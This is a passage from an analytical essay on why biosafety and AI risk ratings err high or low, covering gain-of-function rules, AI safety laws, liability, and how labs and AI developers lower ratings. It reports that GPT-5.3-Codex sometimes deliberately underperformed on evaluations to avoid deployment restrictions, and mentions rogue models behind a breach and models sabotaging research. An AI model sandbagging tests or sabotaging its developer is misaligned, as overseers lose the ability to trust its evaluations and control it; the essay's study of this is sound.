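| Potentially dangerous | Risk-benefit assessment, a plan to keep the work out of the banned category, and review by an independent federal body, normally within 90 days |
| Dangerous | No federal funding |

The policy does not define "substantial risk". Baer (2026) points out in a law firm's briefing, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, that the line between the top two categories is critical and will often need scientific judgement.

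Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator decides whether the proposed work is dangerous and attests to that answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies "under penalty of law" that the application is truthful, and the institution attests that the investigator answered correctly. The funding agency then looks for dangerous work that the investigator and institution missed. The federal review body may also audit up to 25% of negative answers each year, but this is an effective external check only if the auditors can tell from the paperwork what an experiment is likely to produce.

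An investigator or institution that deliberately gives a false "no" can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years. The maximum penalty is the same for failing to recognise and report that a funded project has unexpectedly become dangerous, even if no one was dishonest. The government may also treat one scientist's violation as the institution's.

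The executive order adds another threat by requiring every life-science grant to state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15–30% of the proceeds. If a false answer won a $2 million grant and a court counted the whole grant as the loss, the damages would be $6 million and the whistleblower could receive $0.9–1.8 million. The Act raises S, and it also raises d, the chance of exposure, because colleagues who know what happens in the laboratory have a financial reason to report it.

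Calling a requirement "material" may not settle a False Claims Act case, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but not decisive. Baer expects the Act's reach to depend on the terms of each award.

### Are the guidance and the review body in place?

The policy required agencies to set up the review body within 90 days, by October 18, and to issue guidance within 120 days, by November 17. Another passage allows 180 days for guidance, until January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes that includes NIH notices up to November 16, contains no gain-of-function guidance and advises institutions to keep watching for it. The list does not mention whether the review body exists, and there seems to be no public sign that it does.

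The delay matters to investigators because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects flagged in NIH's 2025 search paused until both the guidance and the review body are ready. Until then, a middle-category rating can stop a project just as a top-category rating does.

### Why the policy pushes both ways

The same penalty can affect an investigator and a university differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project is worth $2 million to each, and a "dangerous" rating would lose all of it. The investigator has other federal grants worth $500,000 a year, and the university receives $100 million a year in federal life-science money. Wrongly rating the project as not dangerous carries a 25% chance of exposure, assuming the review body audits as much as it is allowed to and never misses an error. Exposure means losing the project and five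 years of other funding.

| | Investigator | University |
|---|---|---|
| K, cost of the "dangerous" rating | $2 million | $2 million |
| S, cost of exposure | $4.5 million | $502 million |
| d·S, expected cost of a wrong "no" | $1.1 million | $125.5 million |
| Choice | "No", even if certain the work is dangerous | "No" only if the chance of danger is below 1.6% |

The investigator has the strongest reason to keep the project out of the top category, while the university has a strong reason to suspect almost everything. The rating depends on which of them decides, but the university must rely on the investigator's description of the work.

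The university's caution also depends on whether it believes the threat. Agencies would probably hesitate to cut off a large university over one project. If the university puts the chance of a full ban after exposure at 1%, and otherwise expects to lose only the project, its expected loss falls to $1.75 million and it would answer "no" every time. The example leaves out conscience, careers and the False Claims Act, which would all make a false "no" less attractive.

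Once the review body is working, investigators should be able to err on the side of caution at less risk by choosing the middle category. An investigator whose work is plainly harmless loses only time and paperwork by calling it potentially dangerous. One whose work is close to the banned category risks losing the project, because the reviewers may decide that it belongs there. The middle category could therefore fill up with harmless projects while the ones that most need review stay out. Investigators can also avoid the ban by using private funding, because the ban applies only to federal money, but a university with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year.

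Scientists disagree about which effect will dominate. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Lipsitch's uncertainty seems more reasonable until agencies explain the key terms.

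### Rating high to be safe from blame

Over-classifying work can protect an institution from reviewers' criticism as well as from biological hazards. In *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, a white paper published by a University of Kent research centre in April 2026, Gillum and Vogel argue that "defensibility" shapes biosafety decisions as much as actual risk does. Institutions interpret unclear rules in good faith, but reviewers later judge them by stricter or different standards. Committees respond by choosing controls they can justify to an auditor, including rigid ones that slow low-risk work without making anyone safer.

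In the cutoff model, even a small chance of unfair blame can lead an organisation to rate all its work high. In the model's starting example, the higher level costs $1 million, and a low rating for dangerous work has a 5% chance of leading to a $50 million loss. If there is also a 1% chance that reviewers condemn a correct low rating, causing the same loss, then rating harmless work low costs $0.5 million on average, and the organisation's cutoff falls from 0.4 to 0.25. At 2%, that average cost equals the cost of the higher level, so the organisation does best to rate everything high, and nobody can use its ratings to identify dangerous work.

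Gillum and Vogel draw on a two-day meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026 and on earlier surveys and workshops. Their account is plausible, but they do not count over-classified projects or compare committees under different levels of pressure. Many participants were biosafety professionals, who would gain authority from the changes the paper recommends.

The paper also describes pressures that can push ratings down. Researchers who fear scrutiny and lost funding may withhold information or put off talking to biosafety staff, and the staff may soften their warnings to avoid seeming obstructive. A committee may therefore over-classify the work it hears about, while more worrying work reaches it late or is described in milder terms.

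Vague rules can make ratings inconsistent without pushing them up or down. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants discussed an earlier federal policy on risky pathogen research, which Executive Order 14292 soon ended. They supported the policy's goals but said that two institutions could read the same text very differently. Some also feared that research would move to places with less regulation, which would lower the number of risky projects on record without making the work safer.

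### The biosafety profession's response to NIH

ABSA International, the biosafety association whose members Manheim surveyed, wants NIH to match oversight to risk. Its March 2026 response to NIH's reform plans proposed that low-risk work should need only registration or a quick check by one person, while work with Risk Group 3 and 4 microbes should always go to the full committee (ABSA International, 2026). It also asked NIH to cover unmodified microbes from Risk Group 2 upwards and to stop requiring reports of minimal-risk exposures. Reducing the paperwork for a low rating but not for a high one would raise K and give investigators another reason to describe their work as low-risk.

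The draft that NIH published in August partly meets these requests. Under the current rules, institutions must immediately tell NIH about any overt exposure at BSL-2 involving genetically engineered material (NIH, 2026). The draft would narrow this duty, which would lower d for under-classified work with engineered microbes. It would raise d for work with unmodified microbes, which the current rules mostly leave out. A senior representative of each institution would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time.

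ABSA International attached comments from its surveys of biosafety professionals, and one of them directly describes under-classification for money. The anonymous writer wanted a national online tool to set a mandatory minimum biosafety level based on the microbe's properties, arguing that this would end the "negotiation" between scientists and managers and stop institutions from lowering levels to save on production costs. The comment is one person's complaint, gives no details of a case, and is not the association's position. Another commenter suggested that NIH should consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants, which would raise S without a formal penalty. That comment received nine likes, while the one proposing the online tool received one.

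### Fines for AI developers

No AI law yet bans a model simply because its developer has given it a high rating. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

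The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and carries no fines, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which does. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Those who follow the code are expected to sort these risks into tiers they define themselves, leave a margin for error, and test their models by drawing out the models' capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could.

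| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct it punishes that could affect a rating |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | Breaking the developer's own framework, or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same as in California |
| AI Act, European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent failure to evaluate a model or assess its risks, or misleading information to regulators |

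Neither American law makes a wrong rating an offence in itself. A Californian developer that follows its framework but honestly and wrongly rates a model below High has kept its commitments, and the law exempts statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer could face a fine if it skipped a test its framework required or hid a result. The EU can go further, because a wrong rating caused by careless testing could itself be evidence of a negligent assessment. An honest error after careful testing should still not lead to a fine.

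The American fines are far smaller than the cost of safeguards. In the earlier example of a product that earns $1 billion a month, a $1 million fine equals about 44 minutes of revenue, while monitoring costs $720 million a year. Even if the developer knew it would be caught, that would barely affect its choice unless the authorities found hundreds of violations or the publicity did more damage than the fine. The EU's maximum fine for the same product would be $360 million. The European Commission, which has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026, can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost far more.

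SB 53 also raises d a little, because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But it adds to the burden of a high rating. If a framework promises strict safeguards at High, a developer that assigns that rating now has a legal duty to provide them. Before the law, failing to do so would only have broken a promise. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by weakening the framework, and SB 53 does little to prevent this, since it allows changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

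### Negligence and known danger

A court in a negligence case makes almost the same comparison that sets society's cutoff. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. In the cutoff model, this means comparing K with q·h·H. The court also asks what danger the defendant knew about or should have foreseen, and the rating can become evidence of that.

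A recorded high rating helps a victim prove that the developer foresaw the harm. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. A developer that rated a model High and released it with weak safeguards would create similar evidence against itself. It would also struggle to argue that a criminal's misuse of the model was unforeseeable, since OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes that kind of misuse.

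Avoiding tests does not necessarily protect a developer from liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they must test their products. The fact that nobody else tests is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs were liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Courts have not settled how far such precedents apply to AI models.

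A developer is legally safest with either a high rating and matching safeguards or a low rating backed by serious, well-documented tests. If it can afford the safeguards, it therefore has a reason to rate high when in doubt. If it cannot afford them, or does not want to delay a release, negligence law gives it a reason to rate low, because a high rating would be a written admission that it knew of the danger. Thorough testing can support its defence against a negligence claim, but it also risks revealing dangers.

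Liability affects ratings only if victims can bring a case. They might be unable to trace an outbreak to a laboratory, or an attack to one model's help. US laboratory workers who catch an infection at work can usually claim workers' compensation but cannot sue their employer for negligence, and many state universities have partial immunity from lawsuits. S may therefore be fairly small for the most likely laboratory accident, a worker's infection.

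The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so a high hazard rating with good safeguards will protect a developer less under the directive than under negligence law.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law can make caution legally riskier if developers act together. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

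A developer that rates its own model high and delays it without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so the threat of an antitrust suit should have little direct effect on its rating. The risk is greater for a joint pause, or for a shared threshold at which every developer promises to stop. Companies that lose such a case in the United States can owe three times the damages. The threat of a suit therefore raises K for coordinated caution and could discourage the agreements that Armstrong and colleagues suggested as a way out of the race.

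## How a rating can come out lower without a false statement

The penalties in the previous section mostly apply to lies and broken promises. An organisation can often reach a lower level, or a cheaper version of the same level, without lying or breaking a promise. It can change the work, choose precautions that fall between two levels, read the rule narrowly, rewrite the rule, or test less thoroughly. Changing the work usually makes it safer. The other routes may leave the danger unchanged, although an organisation can take any of them for honest reasons.

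### Changing the work

Often the simplest way to avoid high containment is to stop using the dangerous microbe. The BMBL lists several dangerous viruses whose vaccine strains laboratories may handle at BSL-2. One such strain is Candid #1, a weakened form of Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever in Argentina and normally calls for BSL-4. Researchers can also build a pseudotyped virus, which carries a dangerous virus's surface protein on a harmless particle that cannot replicate. *Going wild* (Honce and Botten, 2026), a review of research on rodent-borne viruses, notes that laboratories relied heavily on pseudotyped viruses to study the COVID-19 virus at BSL-2.

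Laboratories can also use a related virus that is not known to make people ill. Sin Nombre virus, an American hantavirus that can cause fatal lung disease, is in Risk Group 3, but in the United States indoor experiments on infected animals require animal BSL-4. Maporal virus, a hantavirus with no known link to human disease, can infect the same species of mouse as Sin Nombre virus, and those experiments can be done at animal BSL-3.

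These substitutions reduce the real hazard, and graded levels encourage them by making safer work cheaper. But substitutes can reveal less about the real virus. A pseudotyped virus can show how a virus enters a cell, but not how it multiplies or spreads between animals. Weakened strains can also behave unexpectedly. One weakened Junín strain killed more than half of the newborn rodents injected with it, even though they belonged to the species that naturally carries the virus. Newborns given a natural strain through the nose developed lasting infections instead, though the different routes of infection may explain part of the contrast. If results from a substitute do not hold for the real virus, someone may still have to do the high-containment experiment later.

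AI developers can change the work by removing part of a model's dangerous ability. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, two models it released for anyone to download in August 2025. It then trained a copy of the larger model to do as well as possible at hazardous biology and cybersecurity tasks, as a malicious user might. Even this copy did not reach High. The same might have been true without the filtering, so the result does not show how much the filtering helped. But the extra training was a much better check than counting refusals, because users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing.

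### An outdoor laboratory for hantavirus

In the 1990s, researchers in New Mexico wanted to study Sin Nombre virus in deer mice, its natural host, but indoor space at animal BSL-4 was scarce, so they built an outdoor facility deep inside a fenced and patrolled wildlife refuge. Botten, Nofchissey and colleagues (2000), in *Outdoor facility for quarantine of wild rodents infected with hantavirus*, describe 34 closed nest boxes in an enclosure 20 metres square. Wild mice lived in the boxes for up to 18 weeks and could not escape, through snow, heavy rain and temperatures from −7.6 to 41.1°C.

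The facility cost less than $20,000 in 1998. Even if inflation has doubled that figure, it is about half of what the Virginia Institute of Marine Science charges for three years in a 500-square-foot BSL-3 room. Researchers first used the facility to quarantine wild mice and later to infect mice experimentally.

Botten and colleagues argued that their site fell under the safety standards for handling infected wild rodents outdoors, not those for high-containment laboratories. The setting did reduce the risk, because people usually catch the virus by breathing in particles from rodent waste, and open air disperses them. The mice and the virus also came from the surrounding area, so an escape would not have introduced anything new.

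The argument is persuasive for this site, but an outside assessment would be more convincing because Jason Botten helped develop the facility and co-wrote both papers. The argument is less persuasive for some other viruses, such as Andes virus, which researchers in Chile studied using a similar design. Andes virus can spread from person to person, so an infected worker could endanger people who had never been near the mice.

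### "BSL-2 plus"

Laboratories often call a room "BSL-2 plus" or "enhanced BSL-2" when they add some BSL-3 precautions to a BSL-2 laboratory. Typical additions are respirators, a second pair of gloves, gowns that fasten at the back, restricted entry, and a rule that staff open infectious material only inside a safety cabinet. Some rooms also have inward airflow. Enhanced BSL-2 rooms usually lack the expensive parts of BSL-3, which are the sealed construction and its ventilation.

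Neither the BMBL nor the NIH Guidelines define BSL-2 plus as a level. The BMBL calls for laboratories to add precautions based on a risk assessment, so the right additions depend on the microbe and the procedure. For some work, it recommends combining levels. For example, laboratories should grow research quantities of HIV in a BSL-2 facility using BSL-3 practices, and industrial volumes in a BSL-3 facility. The combination makes sense for research quantities because HIV does not normally spread through the air, so careful handling protects the staff and special ventilation would do little for people outside the laboratory.

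BSL-2 plus is harder to justify for an airborne microbe. MRIGlobal's upgraded BSL-2 room, which had inward airflow and a limit on virus concentrations, was safer for coronavirus work than an ordinary BSL-2 room. But a laboratory that added only gowns and gloves could also call its room BSL-2 plus.

An institution that chooses BSL-2 plus avoids most of K. The room is presumably still officially BSL-2, so under NIH's draft policy the institution would also avoid the stricter incident reporting that applies at BSL-3. The added precautions reduce the hazard, but mainly for staff.

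### Reading the rule narrowly: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as precautionary. The model had passed the cut-offs in all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression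 that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy.

OpenAI's version makes some sense as policy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to complete a long campaign of sabotage, however good it is at hacking. But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also thought its own cyber results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy".

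OpenAI acted as though the model had a dangerous cyber ability because it could not rule one out, but it acted as though the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure that reliably either.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterward, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

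*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The critics seem to have the better reading of the text. OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, though it could have amended the framework first. The rating stayed at High throughout, but the narrow reading made the rating's requirements easier to meet without reducing the hazard.

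No authority has publicly settled the dispute. The Midas Project argues that the release also broke California's SB 53. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action seems to have followed. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the framework.

The Midas Project renewed its complaint in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The models had reportedly operated independently for days. This undermines OpenAI's defence for its newer models, but it is little evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI found that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the breach.

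xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has also relied on a narrow reading. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, xAI published a rule in August 2025 that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

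### Changing the rule: version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy

A developer that writes its own rule can also relax the rule before having to comply with it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections activated.

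| Version of the policy | Insiders explicitly outside the security standard |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard stopped covering these insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. It still covered insiders without such access, as well as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It also remained expensive to meet, since Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

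Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was designed for did not justify protection against these insiders. For chemical and biological weapons, it mainly feared that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also judged that the number of employees who could steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. For automated AI research, it mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which involves no theft.

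The argument about AI research is convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker because a single thief could post the weights online, and anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had lowered its requirements just before it had to meet them. The timing looks bad, although a company is also most likely to notice an unnecessary requirement in the weeks before a deadline. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. If it could not, it would have breached its policy without the new wording. Anthropic recorded the change in a public log, so it misled nobody about the text, but the revision did not make the model harder to steal.

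Six weeks earlier, version 2.1 had dropped a different promise, that Anthropic would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic now thought this was too complicated, because dangerous abilities do not appear in distinct groups.

A developer can also choose which of its promises to make legally binding. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. By Gallagher's account, the framework sets out risk tiers without binding safeguards and leaves the more detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

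### Looking less hard

Most rating schemes start work at the lower level and move it up when someone finds a reason to. If a test is too weak to find anything, or nobody runs it, the work keeps the lower rating, and everyone involved can truthfully report no evidence of danger.

In the cutoff model's example, the project had a 20% chance of needing the higher level, above society's cutoff of 10%. The table gives the chance that remains after a test finds nothing, assuming that the test never raises a false alarm.

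| Share of dangerous projects the test detects | Chance of danger after a clean result | Better level for society |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | Lower |
| 30% | 14.9% | Higher |
| 0%, the same as no test | 20% | Higher |

A test that finds no danger justifies the lower level only if it would have caught at least 56% of dangerous projects. A rule based only on whether anyone found danger doesn't account for how likely the test was to find it. In biology, the low ratings of some substitute viruses rest partly on the absence of known human cases, which is evidence of safety only if someone has looked for cases.

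The number of attempts can decide an AI model's test result. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.3-Codex 16 attempts at each scenario in its simulated network attacks.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. On one biology test, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when deciding a rating, which removes this source of under-classification.

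In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and there is no sign that it left the techniques out to obtain a lower rating. It had also finished one round of testing three days late and said the extra time had improved the results. The policy it published that month extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Testing less often may well make the tests better, but a new ability can then go unnoticed for longer.

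A model can also lower its own score. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Outsiders have even less evidence when a developer publishes no test. Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models, on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. Google later said it had run further safety tests, and a week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated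 Deep Think was already running on this newer model. Google may have tested it properly, but for that week the public had only the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

Rules can place the burden of proof on the developer instead. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. A weak test should therefore lead to a higher rating. But Anthropic's own officers decided whether the evidence was good enough, and the company could skip the full assessment for a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested.

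According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, confirmed that it had put pressure on Anthropic to rate its models low, but did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

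## Which way laboratories' ratings err

Laboratories can lower a rating and sometimes have a reason to, but that does not show that their ratings are usually too low. Better evidence would come from external checks, in which someone who does not pay for the containment rates the same experiment again. Several countries require such checks. The checks have revealed some under-classified work, but the available figures do not show how common it is or whether over-classification is more common.

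### When outsiders review the proposed level

The European Union gives outsiders a larger role than the United States does. Anyone who plans to work with genetically engineered microbes must assess the risk and notify a national authority before using a site for the first time. EU law sorts the work into four classes, which broadly correspond to the four biosafety levels. According to the European Commission's *Rapport de la Commission sur l'expérience acquise par les États membres* (2026), the authority must consent before a site is first used for class 2 work, and before each class 3 or 4 use.

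France also asks for an expert opinion. The scientist directing the research assesses the risk, and an expert committee then gives its view on any work in classes 2 to 4 (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2022).

Britain has a similar system, run by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* tells laboratories to wait for consent before starting class 3 or 4 work with genetically modified organisms. For novel work, an inspector may ask how the laboratory used evidence in its risk assessment, but *How do I notify?* says a notification will not necessarily lead to a visit. Australia's gene technology regulator can also review whole categories of work to decide which should count as low-risk or exempt (Australian Government, 2019).

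These reviewers are well placed to measure error in both directions. They could publish how many applications they reviewed, how many proposed levels they raised and how many they lowered. Germany's central reviewers did not publish these figures in their report for 2002, nor did the European Commission in its accounts of inspections between 2014 and 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)266* (2021) gives some totals, including 220 British notifications in 2018 and about 1,000 French requests a year, but not how many of them ended at a different level. So there is no upward or downward reclassification rate to report.

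Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety (ZKBS) advises the federal and state governments on genetic engineering. Its annual report for 2002, the *Tätigkeitsbericht* (2003), shows how many projects the commission and the state authorities placed at each of Germany's four safety levels.

| Safety level | Rated by the ZKBS | Rated by the states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 306 |
| 2 | 12 | 256 |
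| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Published total | 20 | 554 |

The states' figures add up to 564, so one of them is probably a misprint. The ZKBS put 40% of its projects at level 3, compared with fewer than 1% for the states. The ZKBS presumably received the newer and more dangerous projects, so this difference doesn't mean it was stricter. The table omits the level each applicant proposed, so readers can't tell from it who corrected whose rating.

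The ZKBS also explained its decisions in individual cases, which did not all go in the same direction. It assigned level 1 to experiments that put single virulence genes from *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a gut bacterium, into harmless *E. coli*, because the proteins need an injection system to enter human cells and the *E. coli* has none. But it assigned level 2 to an experiment with engineered prion proteins, from the family that causes mad cow disease, because it could not rule out that they would cause disease, although nobody had managed to produce disease with such proteins.

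At least six of the ten scientific experts on the ZKBS had to be people who worked with recombinant DNA, and other seats went to trade unions, industry, environmental groups and similar interests. The commission called for a legal framework that would promote genetic engineering. A panel like this is unlikely to rate everything high to avoid blame, but it may overlook some of the same hazards as the applicants.

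### What European inspectors found

Inspections provide more direct evidence of under-classification, because inspectors compare a laboratory's actual work with what it told the authorities. Between 2014 and 2018, some inspectors found work that laboratories had not reported or had put in the wrong class, which the European Commission described as "possibly leading to insufficient containment measures".

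Later findings are harder to interpret. For 2019 to 2021, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2023) mentions protection that did not match the risk class. From 2022 to 2024, problems with notification and approval included the use of premises not approved for the required containment level. In both cases, the laboratory may have chosen the right class and then failed to provide the containment, which is also dangerous but is a different failure from rating the work too low.

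The problems do not seem to have been very serious. Authorities reported no accidents, defined as significant releases that could be hazardous to health or the environment, in either of the later periods. The European Commission described the problems found between 2022 and 2024 as minor, and laboratories generally fixed them on time. But the Commission relies on reports from national governments and does not publish the individual reports, so outsiders cannot check how each country decided what was minor.

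Some misclassification is probably honest. French applicants struggled to determine the correct containment level for class 2 and 3 work, so the authorities and the expert committee wrote guidance together. This appears to be the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's guide, which members of the expert committee drafted and inexperienced users then tested. The errors arose at the boundary where a higher rating costs most, so confusion and self-interest could both have contributed. If the guide reduced the errors, that would suggest confusion, because better instructions do not make containment cheaper.

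Inspectors probably miss a good deal of under-classified work. Countries inspected between 6% and 100% of their premises in 2019–2021. In the previous period, many countries gave priority to the higher classes, and some checked class 1 and 2 sites only remotely or left them out of their regular inspections. In Germany, researchers had to record work with little or no risk but did not have to notify the authorities of it. Inspectors would therefore give the least scrutiny to a project that a laboratory had wrongly placed in class 1 or 2.

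Inspectors are even less likely to report over-classified work. They check whether the class is correct, so they may notice one that is too high, but the extra containment breaks no rule and needs no correction. If 10 laboratories in 100 rated a project too low and 30 rated one too high, inspectors who recorded only breaches would report the 10 low ratings and none of the 30 high ones.

Accidents are also an unreliable guide. A worker in a British class 2 laboratory caught an infection from a needle while preparing an engineered vaccinia virus, a relative of smallpox. Investigators found an inadequate risk assessment for the procedures, poor needle training and weak emergency plans. The Commission's account does not suggest that the work belonged in class 3, and safer handling might have prevented the infection without a change of class.

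### Few American projects in the highest-risk categories

No national panel in the United States reviews the biosafety level of most experiments. Some categories of unusually dangerous research do get extra federal review. These categories are separate from biosafety levels, but researchers and institutions are similarly tempted to keep their work out of them.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved microbes and toxins on a special list. Such work counted as "dual-use research of concern" only if someone could reasonably expect the results to be misused to cause serious harm. About 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year therefore had to be considered for the category, and the number that ended up in it must be lower.

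The other figure concerns enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful and that might cause a pandemic. From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects to its parent department for review. Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth.

Four referrals in seven years is a small number for an agency that funds so much research on infectious disease. Institutions and NIH staff may have kept dangerous projects out of the category, or very few projects may have belonged there. The number of referrals is not enough to tell which, because the four could be all the projects that qualified or only four of 40.

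Dividing the four referrals by the number of projects on listed agents would not solve this, because the two policies cover different research and a project that ran for several years could appear in the annual figures several times.

Researchers may also have changed their plans before a referral. A committee at NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, decides whether a proposal needs the department's review. If it does, the applicant can go ahead with the review, remove or change the part that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Dropping the dangerous experiment makes the work safer and also lowers the number of referrals, so some referrals may be missing because the policy worked.

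The Food and Drug Administration and the office that funds medical preparations for emergencies had supported no research in either category as of December 2024. The preparedness office's rules prevent it from funding any proposal that involves gain-of-function research, which at least partly explains why it had supported none.

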